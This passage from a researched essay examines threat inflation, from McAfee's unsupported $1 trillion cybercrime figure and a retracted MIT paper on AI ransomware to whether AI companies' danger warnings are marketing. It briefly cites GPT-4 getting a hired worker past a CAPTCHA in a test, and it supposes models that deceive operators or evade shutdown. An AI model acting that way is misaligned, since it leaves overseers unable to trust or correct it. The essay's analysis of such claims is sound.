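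Florêncio and Herley's paper also gives readers ways to check a survey. It recommends ignoring any survey that does not explain its method, and looking for the median loss (that of the victim in the middle) as well as the mean, because a mean far above the median indicates that a few answers dominate the total. For American wealth the mean is about four times the median, and Florêncio and Herley consider anything more unequal than that infeasible to survey reliably. A 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner exceeded that ratio, with a median loss of $200 and a mean of $857. Most of the surveys Florêncio and Herley examined gave no median.

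The two researchers worked for Microsoft, which might want cybercrime to look smaller, since criminals often exploit flaws in its software. Their possible bias hardly matters here because anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### From a news release to a presidential speech

The most famous estimate of the cost of cybercrime in the period was $1 trillion a year. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), writing for the news organisation ProPublica, traced it to McAfee, which sells antivirus software.

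In 2008 McAfee commissioned a report on data theft and put a public relations official, Sal Viveros, in charge of it. A marketing firm surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world, and researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers, interviewed some of the respondents and helped write the report. The companies in the survey had lost an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property. A Purdue University release (2009) gave the total as $4.6 billion.

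The $1 trillion figure appeared in the news release McAfee issued to announce the report at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2009, but not in the 31-page report itself. Viveros explained three years later that people had kept asking for a total, so McAfee technology, marketing and sales staff had worked one out. They multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies in the countries surveyed. At $4.6 million each, a trillion dollars implies about 217,000 companies, so the result was more than 200 times the survey's total. The calculation was sound only if the executives had estimated their losses correctly and the companies that answered were typical of those that had not. McAfee published nothing at the time that would have let readers judge either assumption.

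Jackie Rees Ulmer, one of the Purdue researchers, saw a draft of the release a few days before publication and told McAfee she was concerned about the number. She could not remember her exact words but was almost certain she had called it unsupportable. Viveros said Purdue never told McAfee that. Another contributor, a Brazilian security consultant, wrote on his blog a week after the release that he could find nothing in the report that would lead to such a figure. Ross Anderson, also listed as a contributor, first heard of the figure when McAfee announced it, and called its intellectual quality "below abysmal".

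In May 2009 President Obama used the estimate in his first major speech on cybersecurity. The government review he was presenting cited McAfee's news release as the source. Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, said she had been comfortable with the number because it seemed to come from Purdue. She stopped using it after inquiring further, but McAfee printed it again in a 2011 report, and in July 2012 the director of the National Security Agency, General Keith Alexander, cited it while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

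Alexander also credited Symantec, another antivirus company, with an estimate that American companies lost $250 billion a year to intellectual property theft. Maass and Rajagopalan could not find out where the number came from. Symantec had taken it from elsewhere, and its footnote cited a paper that did not contain it. The source Symantec meant to cite led back to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document, which attributed it to the US Trade Representative. That office referred the reporters to a US Chamber of Commerce paper, which cited the FBI.

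Symantec, the FBI and the Chamber of Commerce all repeated the same $250 billion figure of unknown origin, so someone who heard it from all three might have mistaken the repetition for independent agreement.

McAfee's own evidence did not support $1 trillion, so the figure meets the narrower definition of threat inflation. Nobody has shown that the company knew it was wrong. The staff who produced it may have believed their multiplication was sound, and both McAfee and Symantec defended their figures. When SecurityWeek's *The Myth Of That $1 Trillion Cybercrime Figure* (2012) accused Symantec of inventing a separate $388 billion estimate, the company replied that it had surveyed consumers in 24 countries and that self-reported data was a standard research method. The reply was accurate but did not address Florêncio and Herley's criticism of the standard method itself.

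McAfee later paid for a more careful estimate. CSIS (2013), a Washington think tank, enlisted economists and security researchers and put the annual loss to the US economy at $100 billion. The earlier $1 trillion figure covered the whole world. The American economy was around a quarter of the world's at the time, so the CSIS figure corresponds to roughly $400 billion worldwide. McAfee sponsored both estimates, so its commercial interest cannot explain the difference, which more likely comes from who did the calculation and how.

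### Weak evidence for a real threat

The figures were part of a wider argument about whether the United States was exaggerating the danger of cyberattacks. Brito and Watkins suspected that a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming, in which the companies that sell security to the government also drum up demand for it.

Brito and Watkins build much of their case by checking the evidence behind the warnings. Officials often said that outsiders probed military computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked, so a count of probes does not show how many computers were broken into. They also examined *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, which described a foreign attack that would kill thousands of Americans in fifteen minutes. The book cited blackouts in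 North America in 2003 and Brazil in 2007 as evidence that hackers could bring down a power grid. A joint US and Canadian investigation had found that no malicious software contributed to the North American blackout, and three Brazilian investigations had blamed the 2007 blackout on soot and dust on power-line insulators.

CITP's reply concedes much of this, including the errors about blackouts and that defence contractors were eager to profit, but maintains that the threat is real. It argues that if someone tries your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood, and that an accidental blackout shows an attacker could cause one on purpose. It also argues that nobody demands exact figures on foreign spies and the damage they do before paying for counter-intelligence. Finally, it says researchers were discussing these weaknesses long before the contractors arrived, so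 a wish for contracts cannot explain why people first started to worry.

The last of these arguments is the strongest, because it relies on warnings from people who did not yet have that motive. The argument from accidents is weaker, because accidents show that an attack is possible but are little evidence that anyone is able and willing to carry one out. The two sides are also closer than they sound. Brito and Watkins call the risks "no doubt real and pressing", but object to regulating and spending on the basis of claims that the public cannot check.

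Brito and Watkins accept one piece of evidence without reservation, the Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in June 2010. It attacked industrial control systems and apparently damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Engineers could take the code apart and see how it worked. Stuxnet confirmed part of what Clarke and Knake had feared, that software could wreck physical machinery, but it did not strengthen the evidence in their book. Brito and Watkins add that a single case cannot show how likely such an attack is on a power grid or a railway.

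Clarke and Knake attributed the lack of evidence to attackers keeping their best weapons in reserve. This may be true of some attackers. But if major attacks and their absence both count as support for the theory, then nothing that happens can count against it, and the absence is not evidence either way.

Cormac Herley later argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that much security advice has this problem. Breaking into a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow. For example, refuting the claim that everybody must change their passwords every 90 days to be secure would require finding someone who is secure without doing so, and nobody can prove that a person is secure. The list of precautions therefore grows as new attacks appear, and no evidence can show that a precaution on it is unnecessary.

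The solution is to ask for a narrower claim that an experiment could refute, such as that a precaution stops a particular attack or reduces the number of break-ins by a stated amount. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley stresses that every claim about security holds only under certain assumptions. For instance, some precautions make no difference once an attacker has installed a program that records every keystroke.

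### The claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware events to "threat actors utilizing AI". Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's business school and the other two at Safe Security, which sells software for measuring cyber risk.

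The percentage comes from dividing 2,272 attacks by 2,811. The paper describes 2,811 as the number of incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it matches the total for 2024 of just ten gangs, listed in a table later in the paper. The 2,272 attacks are the total for the eight of those gangs that the paper counts as AI users.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted towards the 80.83 percent |
|---|---|---|
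| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** |

The calculation leaves out ransomware gangs outside the table, so the result cannot be a share of all ransomware. It also isn't clear why the percentage excludes two of the ten gangs in the table, since the table presents all ten as associated with AI.

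The method also classifies gangs rather than individual attacks. Once a gang was classed as an AI user, all its attacks went into the total, whether or not they involved AI. The evidence for these classifications was thin. For several gangs, the paper cites advisories by the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, found that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, which had 314 attacks in 2024, the paper cites a web page whose headline predicted that the gang would begin AI-driven attacks in 2025. The source for Funksec is more relevant, a report by the security firm Check Point that describes the gang as allegedly powered by AI. If Funksec were the only gang that qualified, the share would be 2.6 percent.

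The wording of the claim grew stronger with each repetition. In the body of the paper, gangs that use AI were responsible for 80.83 percent of attacks, but in its summary AI "drives" 80 percent of them. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, then told readers of a trade publication that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" in October 2025. He pointed out that it presented Emotet, a malware operation defunct for years, as driven by AI. He also alleged that the authors had ties to Safe Security that the paper did not disclose. The title page did name the two Safe Security employees and their employer, but it listed Michael Siegel, the first author, only under his MIT posts. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board*, an undated page on the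 company's website, lists him as a member.

MIT and Safe Security had other links. Gooding reports that the MIT programme behind the paper is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate on research. Safe Security has advertised algorithms "co-developed with MIT" in *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors*. The paper ends by urging organisations to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, the kind of product Safe Security sells. Gooding was writing for Socket, itself a security vendor, but readers can check her main criticisms against the paper and its sources.

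MIT took the paper down by the end of October, about six months after publication. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), the university replaced it with a note saying that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said that its main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but it is odd for a paper that calls for a way to measure criminals' use of AI to also report a figure for it to two decimal places.

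The 80 percent figure has been discredited, but the true share is unknown. Beaumont said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and Gooding found no support for the claim in large reviews of incidents by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the telecoms company Verizon. Those reviews did describe criminals using AI to write phishing emails and imitate voices. Investigators may not be able to tell whether a chatbot wrote the email that began an attack, so the incident data could miss some uses of AI. Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, but writes in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that hacking groups now actively use it. Concluding from the MIT affair that AI-assisted hacking was a marketing invention would go beyond the evidence, as the paper's claim did.

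### What carries over to AI companies

A frontier AI company's customers are in much the same position as Akerlof's car buyers. They can compare prices and see how well a model writes code, but they cannot easily tell whether it would deceive its operators in an unusual situation. A company that spends heavily on preventing such deception may therefore find it hard to charge more than one that doesn't.

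Estimates of harm from AI are likely to depend on a few extreme cases, as estimates of cybercrime do. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, raising its estimated yearly probability from 0.1 percent to 1 percent adds $90 billion a year to the expected loss. That one judgement could add more to the total than all the ordinary incidents in the data, just as one false answer in a cybercrime survey can add more than all the real victims' losses. Readers should look for the number that contributes most to such an estimate and ask where it came from.

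A university's name can also give a figure credibility it hasn't earned. Hathaway trusted McAfee's trillion-dollar figure because of the involvement of Purdue's researchers, who had analysed the company's survey but not calculated the figure. When an AI company publishes with academics or outside testers, it matters which results the outsiders produced themselves.

The comparison is imperfect because McAfee sold protection from other people's crimes, so its warnings gave nobody a reason to restrict McAfee itself. A frontier AI company that calls its own model dangerous may invite regulation and lawsuits and make customers nervous. Its warning can therefore be more credible than McAfee's, because it can hurt the company's own business. This difference shrinks if the company also sells tools for defending against AI-assisted hackers, because it then profits from fear as an antivirus firm does.

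AI companies also combine roles that cybersecurity divides between vendors and victims. A bank that conceals its losses cannot stop a security vendor from publishing an estimate, and an investigator can compare the two accounts. An AI company tests its own unreleased models, decides which alarming results to advertise, and knows about failures it would rather not discuss. It therefore faces pressure both to exaggerate and to conceal what its records show, and outsiders have no second party's figures to compare with its own.

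Outsiders are also worse placed in AI because they cannot watch a model that a company has not released. Beaumont could contradict the ransomware paper because he had been watching the same gangs himself, and he did not need permission from MIT or Safe Security. Once outsiders get access to a model, however, they can often settle more than McAfee's critics could. A tester can give the model the same task again and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can go back to 2008 and count what thieves took from companies that never noticed the theft.

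## The claim that danger warnings are marketing

Critics accuse frontier AI companies of profiting from fear of their own products. The accusation grew louder in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent.

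The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not". On this modest version of the claim, companies gain money or influence from warnings about a danger that may be real. On a stronger version, companies warn because they benefit from it, and would say much the same if their models were harmless. The public could then learn almost nothing about the danger from the warnings, because their likelihood ratio would be about 1. Only the stronger version is a reason to ignore the warnings, but critics often argue for the modest version and then conclude that the stronger one is true.

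### Four ways a warning could pay

The most common explanation is that warnings about AI's danger advertise its power. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented sums. He calls this criti-hype, a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype."

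Vinsel used "criti-hype" for the work of critics who accept a company's boasts about its technology and turn them into warnings. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for companies' exaggerated self-criticism. Evidence that critics have been credulous about a company's boasts does not show that the company is exaggerating its own faults to promote itself.

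OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) says that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions from the humans running the test, and that writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story. If OpenAI's staff knew how much the humans had helped, leaving this out was threat inflation. The article suggests that the motive was advertising, but OpenAI could also have left out the details because its staff summarized the test in a hurry.

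A company can also use a warning to sell the remedy. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing its ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. He compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million," according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

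Altman had a stake in this claim because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. In the same interview he promised that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases, a policy that looks better if restriction is a sales trick. Earlier that month, reflecting on violent attacks, he had written that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified," as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported. None of this makes him wrong about Anthropic, but he was wrong about who was paying. Anthropic gave the participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and donated another $4 million to open-source security. Free credits can still be good marketing when the recipients include Apple, Google and Microsoft, but a company that simply wanted the flaws fixed quickly would offer them too.

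A company that warns of AI's dangers may present itself as the remedy. Seymour notes that people who fear AI often justify building it by arguing that less careful people will build it if they don't. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they had such fears about DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

A third possibility is that fear leads to regulation that burdens smaller rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected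 them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he stood to gain from lighter rules.

A 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that powerful incumbents can easily exploit AI safety regulation. How much a law favours large companies depends on how legislators write it, including whom they exempt. If every developer had to spend $5 million on safety tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues.

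OpenAI has considered how to hold back new competitors. In October 2022, Altman proposed to its board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. In an email from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." The email documents the motive that Andreessen suspected, but Altman planned to act on it by giving a model away rather than by warning that models are too dangerous to share.

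Finally, talk of distant dangers may distract from present harms. In remarks to the BBC that appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender, who co-wrote *The AI Con*, says the companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes a similar complaint from Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team. She points out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people, while the companies have everyone talking about extinction again.

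The online essay *AGI Hype* argues that AI companies have a financial incentive to steer legislators away from regulating today's AI and towards regulating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at almost every mental task. It compares the effects of each kind of regulation if AGI arrives and if it doesn't. If AGI never arrives, rules for today's AI would limit what the companies earn, while rules for AGI would leave them free to sell ordinary products with few restrictions. If AGI does arrive, current business models probably stop making sense, so the choice of rules matters less to profits.

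The comparison assumes that rules about catastrophe place little burden on the companies unless AGI arrives. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for regulation and independent tests before release. Such tests could delay every new model, including those far from AGI. Even according to the essay, nobody can present evidence about the companies' intentions.

None of the four mechanisms implies that the danger is imaginary. Seymour argues for that separately, on the grounds that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. He argues that researchers who say a model has a goal are describing a regularity in its output, and that those who warn of extinction mistake this description for a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. But a thermostat heats a room without wanting to, and a model that regularly evaded attempts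 to switch it off would be a problem even if it wanted nothing.

### GPT-2, withheld and then released

Critics have called danger warnings marketing since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that predicted the next word in a text and could continue a prompt for a page or more. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and OpenAI released only a much smaller one. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam.

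OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today," and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to give the field time to discuss when to publish such work. OpenAI ended the post by inviting readers excited about language models to apply for jobs.

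Within weeks, the digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. By March, KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that the company wanted hype. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how well GPT-2 wrote, because in 2016 he had struggled to find one plausible sentence in the output of his own dialogue model.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the next about a quarter. The full model followed in November 2019, nine months after the announcement. In OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and described what its partners had found:

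- Cornell University researchers asked people how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for a version half its size, so OpenAI thought that releasing it would add little risk.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

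OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

Altman later called the concern about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he wrote that the worry had nevertheless led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing models step by step so that society can adapt. He has reason to prefer this account, because it presents an embarrassing false alarm as the origin of how OpenAI now sells its products. Still, few people would now argue that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish.

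A warning can turn out to be wrong without having been exaggerated. OpenAI said that GPT-2 might be misused and that the company was unsure what to do, and its evidence supported this. Its partners later confirmed that misuse was possible, though they did not find any. Their finding is also weaker evidence against the warning than it seems, because the public had only smaller versions of the model for the nine months before the full release.

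The episode is equally poor evidence that OpenAI was sincere, because GPT-2 was a research model with no paying customers and the company gave up almost no revenue by withholding it. The decision also brought OpenAI a great deal of attention. The company announced a for-profit arm the following month and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The later conduct of the people involved is more informative. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, left to found Anthropic and continued to warn about AI there. Seven years after the announcement, Altman, who had stayed at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of marketing by fear.

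### Do warnings come when companies need money?

If the companies warn of danger to raise money, their warnings should become more frequent or more extreme when they are raising it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* claims that companies such as Anthropic issue warnings "and then rake in tens of billions of dollars." The Associated Press likewise linked the September 2026 warnings to Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share sales and to the midterm elections. It reported that the companies treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders. A company can exploit a warning this way even if the person who gave it meant to hurt the company.

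The marketing claim fits the timing of other statements poorly. Amodei's best-known essay of 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described the great benefits AI might bring, and he published it while Anthropic was seeking investment. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, so its latest call was not timed for the share sale.

Examples on either side prove little because AI companies are nearly always raising money. Suppose a company spends eight months of every year raising funds or preparing to. Warnings issued at random would fall in those months two thirds of the time, so if seven out of ten warnings came near a funding round, that would be roughly what we'd expect by chance. Warnings and funding rounds would also arrive together, even if neither caused the other, because a more capable model raises new concerns among a company's researchers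 and attracts investors.

A fair test of the timing argument would collect all of a company's public statements about danger, have people who did not know the dates rate how alarming each one was, and compare months with and without fundraising. It would also have to account for model releases. Without such a test, the argument shows only that a financial motive is possible.

### Companies that say the opposite

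If warnings were generally good marketing, most AI companies would probably issue them, but many play down the danger instead. Fortune (2025) divides the industry into an "Nvidia camp" and an "Anthropic camp", and contrasts Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs with the optimism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, mocked "doomers" for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and still says he isn't worried.

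Nvidia's reassurances about AI count against the simple version of the hypothesis, that warning of danger helps any AI company sell its products. But warnings may be profitable only for companies that lead the field and keep their models closed. Nvidia wants to sell chips everywhere, and Meta long gave its models away, so both had reason to play down danger. If so, we would expect Anthropic to warn and Nvidia to reassure, and they do.

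Sincere belief would also explain this pattern. People who feared AI left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and people who did not fear it had no reason to join them. A company that changed its business but kept its staff would help distinguish the two explanations. If a developer stopped publishing its models and the same scientists began warning soon afterward that AI was dangerous, that would be good evidence for the marketing hypothesis.

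The careful version also risks being unfalsifiable, a problem Herley identified in security advice. If Anthropic's warnings and Nvidia's reassurances are both marketing, nothing either company says can count against the theory. Its supporters need to say in advance which company would warn, when, and what it would gain.

Warnings can also hurt a company's standing with the government. President Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex." A company that only wanted favours from this administration would have good reason to keep quiet. A company that issues warnings anyway may be trying to appeal to voters or the next administration, so the hostility makes its warnings more credible but doesn't prove them sincere.

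### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with no AI company to promote are just as worried about the danger as people who have one. If the warnings were just marketing, those without a company to promote should be much less worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

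The survey is strong evidence that people outside AI companies share the fear. It does not show that company staff and outsiders are equally worried, as Alexander claims, because he gives no matching figure for company staff. It also cannot show that the academics reached their views independently. If some of them grew worried because AI companies kept warning them, counting their answers as separate evidence would count the companies' warnings twice.

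Warnings that predate today's AI companies, such as those of the early safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, avoid this problem. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a debate with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared a race in which companies neglect safety.

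OpenAI's executives do not seem to have thought such fears were good for business. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one participant's recollection, but if it is accurate, a senior executive focused on fundraising did not see how warning of catastrophe would help.

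Amodei's record makes it very unlikely that he invented his fears to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because investors can favour alarming views without anyone lying. Suppose 100 people with different opinions about AI try to start companies, and investors fund the ten who believe most strongly that it will be the most powerful technology in history. All ten may have honestly held their views for years, but the public will hear mostly from them. Someone who sincerely feared AI in 2013 can also exaggerate what a particular model did in 2026.

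Alexander's other witnesses gave up money or positions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent.

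These sacrifices are hard to explain as marketing, since someone trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares would not usually give up their own. They show what these employees believed, but many may have believed it before they were hired. If the companies mostly hire people who already think AI is dangerous, some will eventually resign in alarm whatever the models do. An observer could learn more from employees who joined as sceptics and changed their minds after working with the models.

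Some defenders of the companies also point to their spending on safety research as a costly signal. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that three companies had published since January 2022 into nine approaches. It also discussed what the companies could gain from each approach, including a better reputation and more useful products. One approach aims to make a model report its beliefs accurately, which customers also want. Observers should therefore give little weight to research that a company would have funded anyway.

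It is harder to explain a company's decision to stop work on a product as marketing. OpenAI told the Associated Press in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If the pause was long enough to let competitors catch up, it is much better evidence of real concern than a speech or a research paper. A pause of a few days would be weaker evidence, because it would have done OpenAI little harm.

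### Whether warnings pay

All four mechanisms assume that warnings influence someone. The first works only if a warning makes customers or investors think the model is more useful and then spend more. A limited search of research preprints found no study of whether an AI company's own danger warnings raise the perceived usefulness of its products, its sales or its share price. The available studies address related questions.

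The largest experiments tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

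Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, but the result was borderline after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

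The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors were worried about what would be discussed, and a story about extinction can displace one about surveillance even if every reader cares about both. The experiments didn't test this, because they showed some readers extra headlines without removing any. To test displacement, a researcher could count the hearings, articles and research grants devoted to each danger before and after a prominent warning.

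Hoes and Gilardi's results are at most suggestive evidence for the advertising theory. People who think AI is more capable of killing everyone might also think it is better at office work, but they might just want to avoid it. The second experiment measured how powerful people thought AI was, but the published article does not include the result. The data are public, so other researchers could look for it.

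One experiment on warning labels suggests that warnings can put customers off. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices telling users that a chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with them. People who saw the notices trusted the chatbot less and said they were less likely to return to it. The effects were small, at most 0.18 standard deviations. But sycophancy is a defect, so a warning that a model is too powerful might affect customers differently.

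AI companies' advertisements suggest that they do not expect fear to attract ordinary consumers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Fear could still impress investors or large businesses, who get their information elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about whether fear of extinction moves the public. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Big Think that "fear sells", and that a frightening message spreads further when the technology is unfamiliar. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and policy groups, argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Both could be right,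 because people can share a frightening story without acting on it. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, a company that wanted the public to demand regulation would do better to talk about unemployment.

Share prices would offer a more direct test. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) examined whether investors demand higher returns from shares exposed to news about AI risks. It found evidence that at least one of four kinds of risk (privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm) matters to share prices. However, peaks in the news came mostly from laws and government policy, such as the EU's AI Act, so the result is weak evidence of how investors react when a company calls its own model dangerous.

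For a frontier AI company with publicly traded shares, researchers could compare the share price after each new warning with the price predicted from the wider market's movements, as Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan did for security breaches. They would need warnings that did not coincide with a new model, so that they could tell whether investors were reacting to the warning or to the model.

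## Danger claims compared with outside tests

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a company's warning is accurate, whatever the company's reasons for giving it. Anthropic warned in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at breaking into software. In 2025 it had warned that spies had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. Several companies have also warned that their models might help beginners make biological weapons. Outsiders have since checked parts of all three claims, some far more thoroughly than others.

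### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who would use them less carefully. It therefore gave early access, with up to $100 million of free usage, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

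Finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it are different skills, and someone can have the first without the second. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that might let an attacker in. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, for instance to take control of the machine. Attackers need both skills. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, although a working exploit helps them too by proving that a flaw is real.

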